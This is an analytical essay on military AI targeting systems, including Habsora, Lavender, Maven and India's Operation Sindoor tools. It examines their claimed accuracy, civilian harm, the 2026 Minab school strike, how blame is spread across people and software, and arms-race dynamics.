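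By mid-December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, over 300 a day, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2023). The military claimed that its AI targeting system, Habsora, reduced civilian casualties, but critics in the report called the system unproven at best. IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari had said the air campaign's emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy." Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, quotes him as evidence that the argument for AI targeting had shifted from precision to pace.

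The tone changed after journalists revealed Lavender in April 2024. The IDF replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives," as IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reported. In June the IDF (2024) published a longer statement, which it last updated on October 19, 2026. The statement describes Habsora as a tool that suggests physical objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence. According to the IDF, an analyst has to investigate each suggestion, an intelligence officer has to approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

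Israeli officials have been fairly consistent about human control since 2021, but their description of the software has changed. They first said it produced targets and found new terrorists, and later said it organized information. Both descriptions could be literally true. If only an analyst's approval makes somebody a target, then a program that scores people for their resemblance to militants never "identifies" anyone. But the change in wording made the software sound less powerful, more like a filing system.

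The IDF also uses precision in two senses in the June statement. It mainly claims that the tools make intelligence analysis "more precise" and less prone to error, which concerns identifying targets. In the conclusion, it says that using such technology reduces unintended harm to civilians, which concerns the campaign's outcome. It gives no figures for either claim.

Sylvia initially doubted that Habsora could do what the army and the press had implied. To do so, it would have to read data in many formats, judge the reliability of each source, build a target profile and estimate civilian deaths. He thought these abilities would put it far ahead of any comparable system in other militaries. He also doubted that commanders would trust it, and if analysts had to cross-check everything, much of the time saved would be lost. He thought it more likely that the software found patterns and people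 created the targets, which is close to what the IDF said the following June.

The Lavender reports made him less sure. In July 2024 he wrote that they had challenged many assumptions, and that the large number of strikes suggested people were not thoroughly analyzing each target. He added that outsiders can't settle the question unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Israel may have exaggerated what the software did in its 2023 publicity, as his first view would imply, or understated it in its 2024 denials, as the press reports imply.

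### What the officers described

The reports came from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed six intelligence officers with direct experience of these systems in the war. The officers say in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers could accept its output without examining the reasons for it. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was a man.

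According to the officers, the army usually bombed these men at home at night because they were easiest to find there. Three of the six said it used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones. If so, the army used its least accurate weapons on men the software had selected. Two said that in the first weeks the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF denied much of this and said it assessed each target individually.

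The officers are anonymous, so their accounts are hard to check, but not all of them were hostile to the system. One, "B.," said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The accounts are also not fully consistent. Another officer, "E.," said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, but the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks in. If both are right, the period of nearly automatic approval was short.

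Human Rights Watch explains how a system like this probably learns. In "positive-unlabeled learning," programmers start with a group of people the army already considers militants and a much larger group it has not classified. The algorithm finds traits that are common in the first group, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often, and then searches for them in everyone else. But civilians also change phones, especially in a war. Human Rights Watch calls the process largely guesswork, which is too strong if someone tests the results against independent evidence. However, the staff who checked the sample presumably relied on much of the same surveillance data, so they could have repeated some of the software's mistakes.

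### Ten percent of 37,000

Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 percent were marked by mistake, that would be about 3,700 people.

That estimate is rough. With a random sample of 300 names, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The size of the list also depended on the threshold, which B. said officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. People with lower scores are more likely to be civilians, so if the army drew its sample under a stricter threshold, the error rate among all 37,000 was probably higher.

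The rate also depends on what counts as an error. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers. A rescue worker on the government's payroll might therefore have counted as a correct result, although the laws of war generally treat such workers as civilians.

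The same figures would support a much more flattering claim. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. If around 2.26 million of them were not militants and Lavender wrongly marked 3,700, it correctly cleared more than 99.8 percent of non-militants. An official could truthfully announce "over 99 percent accuracy" even though one in ten of the people Lavender marked was not a militant.

The IDF rejects the premise of the calculation, saying that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" and that inclusion in it is never sufficient grounds for targeting someone. If analysts investigated each name independently, they would have removed many of the wrong ones, and the error rate among people the army struck would be lower than 10 percent, but if they only checked that the person was a man, they would have removed almost none of the men Lavender had marked wrongly.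 Human Rights Watch could not establish how far the army combined these tools with other intelligence. The 3,700 is therefore an estimate, based on the officers' account, of wrong names in a database, not of people killed by mistake.

Slower checks were possible. At one hour per name, 200 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 23 days to review 37,000 people. The targeting directorate had hundreds of staff, though they had other work too. Such checks would have meant fewer strikes in the first weeks, when, according to B., superiors were shouting for more targets.

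Yet a perfect list would have saved only a minority of the civilians killed in such strikes. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, and ten of the 100 targeted men are actually civilians. Then 1,010 civilians die. Removing the ten wrong names beforehand would have reduced civilian deaths by 11 percent, to 900. Better identification would not prevent the remaining deaths, which result from the decision to bomb men at home with their families.

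### Counting the people in the house

Before a strike, an army is supposed to estimate how many civilians it will kill, and software can help with that too. Abraham's sources said that the software miscounted the civilians in each household, and that the army sometimes struck a home when the target was out because nobody had checked in real time.

Human Rights Watch describes one reason such estimates might be wrong. In October 2023 the IDF told civilians to leave northern Gaza and tracked more than a million mobile phones to see who had gone. Officers showed reporters a map of 620 blocks, colored by the extent of evacuation, and said it helped determine which weapons they could use where. But phone masts give only an approximate position, Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and bombing had damaged the telephone network. A family whose phones have run out of power can seem to have left. In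 May 2024 Human Rights Watch also found data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake, that included population figures matching a ten-year-old census. The organization could not confirm how the army used the data.

Sylvia, by contrast, saw no reason to doubt Israel's casualty estimates, given how closely it watches Gaza. His argument is reasonable for a single house that a drone has observed for days, but weaker for hundreds of strikes a day, when nobody can watch every house for that long.

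But good estimates don't necessarily save lives. Sylvia believes that most of the civilian deaths in Israeli air strikes were intentional and accounted for. B. recalled that before a strike on a Hamas battalion commander on December 2, 2023, the officers knew they would kill more than 100 civilians. An accurate forecast reduces harm only if the commander's limit on civilian deaths is low enough for the forecast to exceed it. In the war against the Islamic State, the US command normally set that limit at zero for strikes on low-level commanders, according to General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign. For Osama bin Laden, he said, it would have been 30.

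### Somalia before and after Maven

Israel used these tools from the start of the war in Gaza, so there is no period without AI for comparison. There is one in Somalia, where American special forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years on either side of that date, using the reports that Airwars collects on alleged American strikes.

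| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths are due to more strikes and 19 to a higher death rate per strike. The split depends somewhat on the method, since applying the later rate to the original 64 strikes attributes only 8 of the additional deaths to the higher rate.

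The rise in deaths per strike is also less certain. In both periods, strikes that harmed civilians killed between two and three on average, so the rate rose because these strikes made up a larger share of the total. With only about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and 31 in the second, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

Neither increase can be attributed to AI, because the rules for strikes also changed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. Shabibi adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military came to use private contractors more. Each of these changes could increase the number of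 strikes, and looser rules could also make them deadlier. The new rules took effect during the last months of the "before" period, so that period includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

Later totals also suggest that policy matters more than software. According to Common Dreams, the US carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 alone under Trump, compared with 48 during Obama's eight years as president and 51 during Biden's four. Maven was presumably much better in Biden's years than in 2018, yet strikes were far less frequent. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports a new record with Trump back in office. AI may still have helped the military find more targets, one of Maven's purposes, once it had permission to strike them.

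The number of deaths is disputed. The think tank New America counted between 6 and 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Even the upper figure is well below the 79 deaths in Shabibi's analysis for two of those four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with fair reporting or American confirmation. Shabibi's two periods add up to 104, so his analysis probably includes less well-supported reports. Including them is defensible because few reporters in Somalia can reach the site of a strike, but it makes the totals less certain.

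Early Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10 percent, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi cites. The book does not tie these figures to Somalia. The models may have done better there because programmers first trained them on drone footage from that country. In an NPR interview with Burnett and Kelly (2026), Manson said people had told her that the military can control such errors rather well, but she thought this claim needed continual testing.

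Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia, though this leaves open whether AI increased it. He acknowledges that the Pentagon's refusal to say which strikes used AI makes AI's role in civilian deaths nearly impossible to establish. Palantir told him that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war," but his article includes no figures from the company to support this.

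### India's 94 percent

In October 2025, Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni told reporters that AI had been more than 94 percent accurate in "locating and enabling targeting" during India's May 7 to 10 fighting with Pakistan, which India calls Operation Sindoor, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. Sahni had been in charge of the Army's information systems during the fighting. The software combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of Army records on Pakistani radio emissions, including which equipment sent them, where it moved and which unit it belonged to.

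Sahni explained the figure as the ability to pinpoint where a gun or missile unit would be on the border. This is a claim about finding targets, not about weapon accuracy or civilian harm. Another Tribune headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, attributes to the Army a claim about hitting targets. An army can locate 94 percent of the guns it is looking for and still miss many of them when it fires, or not fire at all.

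In press accounts of his briefing, Sahni did not explain how the Army calculated the figure. It could be the share of predicted positions that another sensor later confirmed, or the share of Pakistani units that the software found. The figure also depends on how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. Five kilometers would be close enough for planning patrols, but an artillery crew needs a position within tens of meters. A system that learns from radio emissions might also miss a unit that keeps its radios silent, and the enemy could fool it with a transmitter on a truck.

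Other parts of the briefing relate more directly to accuracy. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that an Army-developed application forecast wind and weather 48 hours ahead, which helped crews aim long-range artillery. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) adds that AI tools summarized the previous three hours of fighting for commanders. These uses are plausible, and better wind data should make shells land closer to the aim point. Unlike Admiral Cooper, Sahni gave an accuracy figure for AI, but outsiders can't check it.

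### How AI could reduce harm

Missile defense is the clearest case in which more accurate software protects civilians. A Lieber Institute article credits AI with raising the success rate of Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets, to over 90 percent, but gives no earlier figure. An incoming rocket is easy to tell from a civilian and few people are near it in the air, so intercepting it is usually precise in every sense.

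Although Sylvia criticizes Israel, he makes a good case that AI could help with strikes on ground targets. In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), he argues that software can process far more intelligence than analysts can, which should give them a fuller picture of a possible target. An army could require a very high score and then confirm it with other sources, such as a human informant. In his earlier article for RUSI, he adds that planners could compare the likely effects of different bombs and times of day much faster than by hand, and choose a smaller bomb or cancel the strike. Tired analysts make mistakes even without software, and B.'s point about grieving soldiers is also fair. AI should be compared with the decisions that people would otherwise make in the same war.

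An army can use the time that software saves either to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. If it triples the number of strikes, each must kill two-thirds fewer civilians on average to keep the total constant. In Somalia, holding the toll at 25 over 153 strikes would have required 0.16 deaths per strike, less than half the earlier rate. More strikes might end some wars sooner or replace ground fighting that would kill even more people, but this is a claim about strategy that the software's accuracy does little to support.

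Armies could collect the data to settle much of this, some of it without risk to anyone. To test identification, they could give analysts old cases whose facts are now known, let half of the analysts use the software, and compare the mistakes. They could also add people known to be civilians to the software's suggested targets and count how many the analysts reject, much as airports test screeners with fake images of weapons. Without such a test, a 99 percent approval rate could mean either that the software is very accurate or that nobody is checking its suggestions.

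Checking casualty estimates requires a record of predicted and actual deaths for every strike. If an army predicted two civilian deaths on average and found five, its software or its assumptions would need correcting. Sylvia stresses that models need this feedback to improve and can get worse without it. He notes a claim in Abraham's report that the IDF had stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. If that is true, the IDF lacks the data to know whether its tools reduced errors in those strikes. DeCamp writes that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia.

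To measure the software's effect on a whole campaign, an army would have to introduce it in some units before others, keep the rules for strikes the same, and compare civilian deaths per strike and in total. It would also have to record which strikes used AI. Centcom said in the al-Rawi case that it had no way of knowing whether a particular strike had used AI, but adding one field to the strike log would record this for future strikes. An army could publish yearly totals without revealing how the software works.

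## How announcing AI affects who is held responsible

If an army has advertised its use of AI and a strike kills the wrong people, the public can blame the AI as well as the people involved. Some critics argue that publicizing AI helps officials by encouraging responsibility diffusion, the spreading of a decision over so many people and machines that no one is clearly answerable. The commander can blame the software, the company that built it can blame the data, and the person who entered the data may no longer be in the army.

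Officials usually say that people make the decisions, and a government that wanted to blame machines would be unlikely to keep repeating that. Admiral Cooper, Captain Hawkins and the Israeli military have all insisted that people decide and software only helps. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a commentary by a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, likewise classes Maven, Claude, Habsora and Lavender as decision-support systems, with people making the decisions.

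A government can truthfully say that a human made the decision without identifying that person. The assurance also attributes any mistake to a person rather than the software before anyone has investigated. This protects the software's reputation and leaves outsiders with nobody in particular to question.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the operator of an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who rarely flew by hand at high altitude and suddenly had to when ice blocked the speed sensors and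 the autopilot disconnected.

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter icon, and that the crew trusted the icon over data that contradicted it. She attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions. The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the mistake to the crew's stress and expectations.

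Militaries don't always let operators take the blame. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people for the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but prosecuted none of them. It punished nobody for the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Accountability was limited in both cases even though no one had publicly claimed that AI chose the target, so limited accountability after an AI-assisted strike doesn't prove that AI reduced it.

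### Who "the human" is

American and Israeli officials have worded the promise differently, and the wording affects what an investigator could later do with it.

| Speaker | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, Centcom, 2024 | "A human" | Whether each step that used AI went right |
| Hawkins, Centcom, March 2026 | Not the tools | Targeting decisions |
| Cooper, Centcom, March 2026 | "Humans" | What to shoot, what not to shoot, and when |
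| Head of AI at Unit 8200, 2023 | "People of flesh and blood" | The final decision |
| IDF, June 2024 | An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander | Whether the software's suggestion holds up, whether to approve the target, and whether to strike |

The IDF's June 2024 statement is the most useful for assigning responsibility because it names three jobs. An investigator could ask who was doing each job on a given night and what they wrote down. The American statements name no jobs, so "humans" could mean a lawyer, a targeting officer or the admiral.

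Adding approvers can also make each one less careful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an analyst who knows nobody else will check catches 90 percent of wrong targets, while three people who each assume the others have checked catch only 30 percent each. Together the three miss 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for the lone analyst. If they approve a wrong target, each can truthfully say that two colleagues approved it too.

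Responsibility for a strike can be spread across many people before anyone approves it. For example, a clerk might correctly record a building as a barracks. Ten years later the building is a clinic and the clerk has another job. A model ranks the building highly because the database lists it as a barracks, and nobody asked the programmers to make it check whether entries are current. The analyst sees a high rank and a matching database entry and takes them for two separate sources, though the rank is based on the entry. The approving officer has a long queue and sees that an analyst has signed. The commander set the pace but never looked at this building, and the contractor delivered the software that the contract described. Any of them might have prevented the strike, but none did anything obviously outrageous.

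Crootof adds two reasons why this might get worse. Contractors have indemnity from product liability, so a defect does the company little harm beyond hurting its chance of future contracts. She also thinks language models may encourage "moral offloading," in which an operator feels better about a hard ethical decision after delegating it to a machine.

### Experiments on blame

Several researchers have tested whether people blame humans less when a machine is involved. In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh reported a survey experiment on undesirable outcomes such as failed missions and civilian casualties. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed the people who had designed and programmed it.

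Other studies found that people excuse humans to some extent. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer also found in their experiments that greater autonomy reduced the blame on operators. These findings don't directly contradict Walsh, because people can blame a general somewhat less and still blame him.

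Three surveys in *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, asked people to judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to decide whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike might kill a child, and canceling it risked a terrorist attack. Seventy-two percent of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally, and 51 percent the drone. Among these respondents, more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, depending on whether they launched or canceled the strike. Malle and colleagues suggest that people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's actions.

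If that is right, saying "a human decided" may deflect blame better than saying "the computer decided," because the public accepts following orders as a soldier's excuse. If autonomy reduces the blame on operators, assuring the public that a human decided might also increase it. Nobody has tested either effect directly, because none of these experiments varied what a government had announced beforehand. They also told participants who or what had made the decision, which the public seldom knows after a real strike.

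### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab learned that Tehran was being bombed and began calling parents to collect their children. According to AP (2026), one father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a ride to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was coming. Ten minutes later, the first father heard the explosions. The strike hit the school at around 10:45, and the building collapsed.

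Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, according to AP. Of these, 123 were children, all 13 or younger, and 26 of the 34 adults worked at the school. The group estimates that 157 to 168 people died and 95 to 111 were injured. Iranian death tolls range from 168 to about 180. AP could not determine how many munitions hit the building, but according to later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it. No party to the war other than the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

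The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military.

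The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. They describe several opportunities to catch the mistake. As early as 2019, an analyst noticed that the building had become a school but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

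Staff cuts removed another check. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's units for limiting civilian harm by about 90 percent, that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, a former official, told AP that the cuts had also stopped work on updating the military's no-strike list, which his colleagues already knew was out of date.

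### What AI did and did not do

Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The system was therefore probably involved in the Minab strike, but supporting a strike can mean anything from suggesting the target to displaying it on a map.

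There is no public evidence that a model mistook the school for a base. The outdated record was at least as old as Project Maven, which began in 2017. Three weeks after the strike, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that the compound would have been a "deliberate target," which planners choose in advance from a list compiled over decades. They said AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. That gap is alarming in general but explains little about Minab, because the skies were clear and the error was already in the files.

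AI seems to have contributed mainly by making the work faster. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. They also said investigators counted overreliance on AI as one of three failures, along with outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. Some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

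This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's account, in which databases did contain warnings and commanders went ahead anyway. Perhaps Maven never displayed the warnings, in which case the software gave people false confidence. Or perhaps the staff who expected a flag were not the commanders who ignored one, in which case the commanders had the information and chose to move quickly. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, notes that some details still depend on officials' accounts, and only the full report is likely to settle which explanation is right.

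Using more AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. In the day or two before a strike, reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. Nobody has established whether anyone did so before this strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts now want targets checked automatically against services such as Google Maps. This safeguard would be inexpensive and would not need an advanced model.

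### How the blame moved

President Trump first blamed Iran, telling reporters on March 7, without evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran," ProPublica reported. Four days later The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026).

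Meanwhile, critics suspected that AI had played a part in the school strike, because its use in the campaign had just become public. On March 11, the day Cooper praised the AI tools in his video, his command neither confirmed nor removed that suspicion. It declined to comment on the strike or any role AI had played in it, citing the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A week later, Albergotti's sources shifted the blame to people, namely the analysts who build target lists. This account was probably right about the origin of the error, but it was also convenient for the current leadership and for Maven, since it blamed a large, anonymous group whose work went back years. A US official similarly told Cohen later that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers. Other sources blamed Hegseth's cuts and the commanders who bypassed the warnings. Crootof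 had already argued in April that blaming AI would be a mistake even if it turned out to be involved, because the Pentagon had designed a bad decision process and dismantled the safeguards.

In September, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." That may well describe its contract accurately. But if Centcom personnel were relying on Maven to detect deficiencies, then nobody was responsible for a task that both sides considered important. Erfan's headline said the Pentagon was blaming AI, although the text lists AI as one of three causes and the Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything.

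Trump changed his account without accepting responsibility. In late June he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. But he also cited AI, which had been suspected of a role in the strike, as a reason to doubt the evidence. He suggested, again without proof, that images of missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated."

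The American record therefore gives little support to the idea that officials publicize AI to blame it. No official has publicly attributed the school strike to software. Responsibility has spread mainly because officials have stayed silent while anonymous sources have each added a cause. No named person has answered for any of these causes.

### What the law still attributes

Using software does not change who is legally responsible for an attack. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them.

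It is difficult to hold anyone legally responsible for wartime accidents. Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and Crootof writes that nobody should be criminally liable when nobody acts willfully. A state is likewise responsible only if it has committed an internationally wrongful act. Crootof considers these standards appropriate but thinks they leave a loophole, since neither international nor domestic law gives accident victims a remedy. She proposes a mechanism to compensate them and make governments more accountable for these accidents.

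The ignored warnings could therefore matter more in law than the role of AI. The strike would look like an accident if nobody had reason to doubt the record. But if commanders knew the intelligence was out of date and had time to check it, the United States may have broken its duty to verify targets, even if no individual committed a crime. In September, UN-backed experts cited possible American war crimes in the Iran strikes, according to Chennamkulath's newspaper, the New Indian Express.

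### Can people keep up?

Oliverio reported that the September 16 congressional hearing raised the question of whether people can authenticate targets as fast as AI produces them. To authenticate a target, someone has to confirm that the building is what the file describes and that the evidence is recent. If an officer has time to approve a target but not to make these checks, a promise that humans make the final decision is true but would provide little assurance.

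How fast a military can strike and still check its targets depends on how many people do the checking. The Iran war began at a pace of roughly a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each target took an expert half an hour to check, which is an assumption, a thousand would take 500 hours. Ten people working ten-hour days would finish in five days, and one person would need fifty. Centcom's civilian-harm team once had ten people but had only one by the start of the war. Most fixed targets had been on a list for years, so much of this checking could have been done in advance. Moving targets can't be checked that far ahead, but for a building like the school, the shortage was of reviewers more than of time.

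In Albergotti's article, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review." In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Tim Kaine raised questions that would be just as important if the military had no AI. He asked how analysts report concerns about a target, what happens after they do, and why the school stayed on the list for years after an analyst had warned about it (Senator Kaine's office, 2026).

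### How AI could make decisions easier to trace

Software can also make it clearer who did what. People forget conversations and misremember how sure they were, but a targeting program can automatically record which sources it used, which version of the model ranked the target, what warnings appeared on the screen, and who opened the file and for how long. With such a log, an investigator would not need an anonymous Israeli officer to reveal that he spent 20 seconds on each name. The analyst's 2019 note on the Minab school also became important evidence because it was stored in a database, even though it was the wrong database.

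Since the deadly strike on a school in Iran, Palantir has given Maven the ability to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Centcom has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). If the software flags a target and an officer strikes it anyway, the record will show that the officer was warned. But if the software flags nothing, the officer has a better excuse than before. Centcom personnel were reportedly already relying too much on Maven to catch errors. The program could limit this by listing what it did not check as well as what it did.

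A log cannot show whether someone was thinking when they clicked "approve," though thousands of approvals after a few seconds each would strongly suggest they were not. The log also has to exist in a searchable form. In the al-Rawi case, a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent of a comprehensive internal investigation, but Centcom still could not say for certain whether the strike had used AI.

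A log helps only if someone outside the chain of command can read it. Cohen's sources said Centcom had "locked down" the interviews from the Minab inquiry, letting only a handful of officers see them, and had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version in April, and in May Cooper told lawmakers that the inquiry was "coming to an end," according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July senators demanded the complete report and a public, unclassified version, in a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026). In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the November 3 elections at the earliest,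 according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg story. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what went wrong.

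## How rivals respond, and when announcements feed an arms race

When an American official praises AI to voters at home, Chinese officers also read the statement and have to plan for the chance that it is true. This can worsen a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond. If Washington buys targeting software to defend Taiwan, Beijing may fear a first strike on its missiles and buy its own software, which Washington then takes as proof that it was right to worry. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* attributes much of this to perception, since one government's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another.

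Each side can believe that the other started it. In early 2026 the press reported that the Pentagon was talking with AI companies about automated scans of China's power grids, to find flaws it could exploit in a conflict. A person familiar with the Pentagon's view called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China." When a Chinese television reporter quoted this at a briefing, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

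### From a claim to a budget

An announcement can speed up a rival's program only if the rival's analysts find it at least somewhat credible. The rival's planners then ask what would happen if they ignored the claim and it turned out to be true. This leads them toward worst-case planning, and the armed services use the planners' conclusions to ask for money. When the rival announces its own program, planners in the first state face the same question.

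Suppose an American official announces software that can find most of a rival's mobile missile launchers within minutes. The rival can prepare by buying decoys and moving its launchers more often, or it can ignore the claim. The table shows, in invented units, how much worse off each choice leaves the rival than the choice it would have made if it had known whether the claim was true.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
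|---|---|---|
| Rival prepares | 0 | 2 |
| Rival ignores the claim | 10 | 0 |

If p is the rival's estimate of the chance that the claim is true, ignoring it has an expected cost of 10p, and preparing has an expected cost of 2(1 − p). Preparing is the better choice when

10p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/6.

For example, if a rival gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true, ignoring it costs 2 on average and preparing costs 1.6, so the rival spends the money even though it thinks the claim is probably false.

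Deterrence requires the rival to be more confident that the claim is true. In the earlier invented example of a rival considering an attack, the announcement worked only if the rival thought it more likely true than false. The two sets of numbers are separate, but a plausible reason for the gap between the thresholds is that a government gives up much less by using decoys than by forgoing a war it wants. With these numbers, a claim that the rival considers between 17 and 50 percent likely to be true would prompt it to start a program against the announcing state without deterring an attack.

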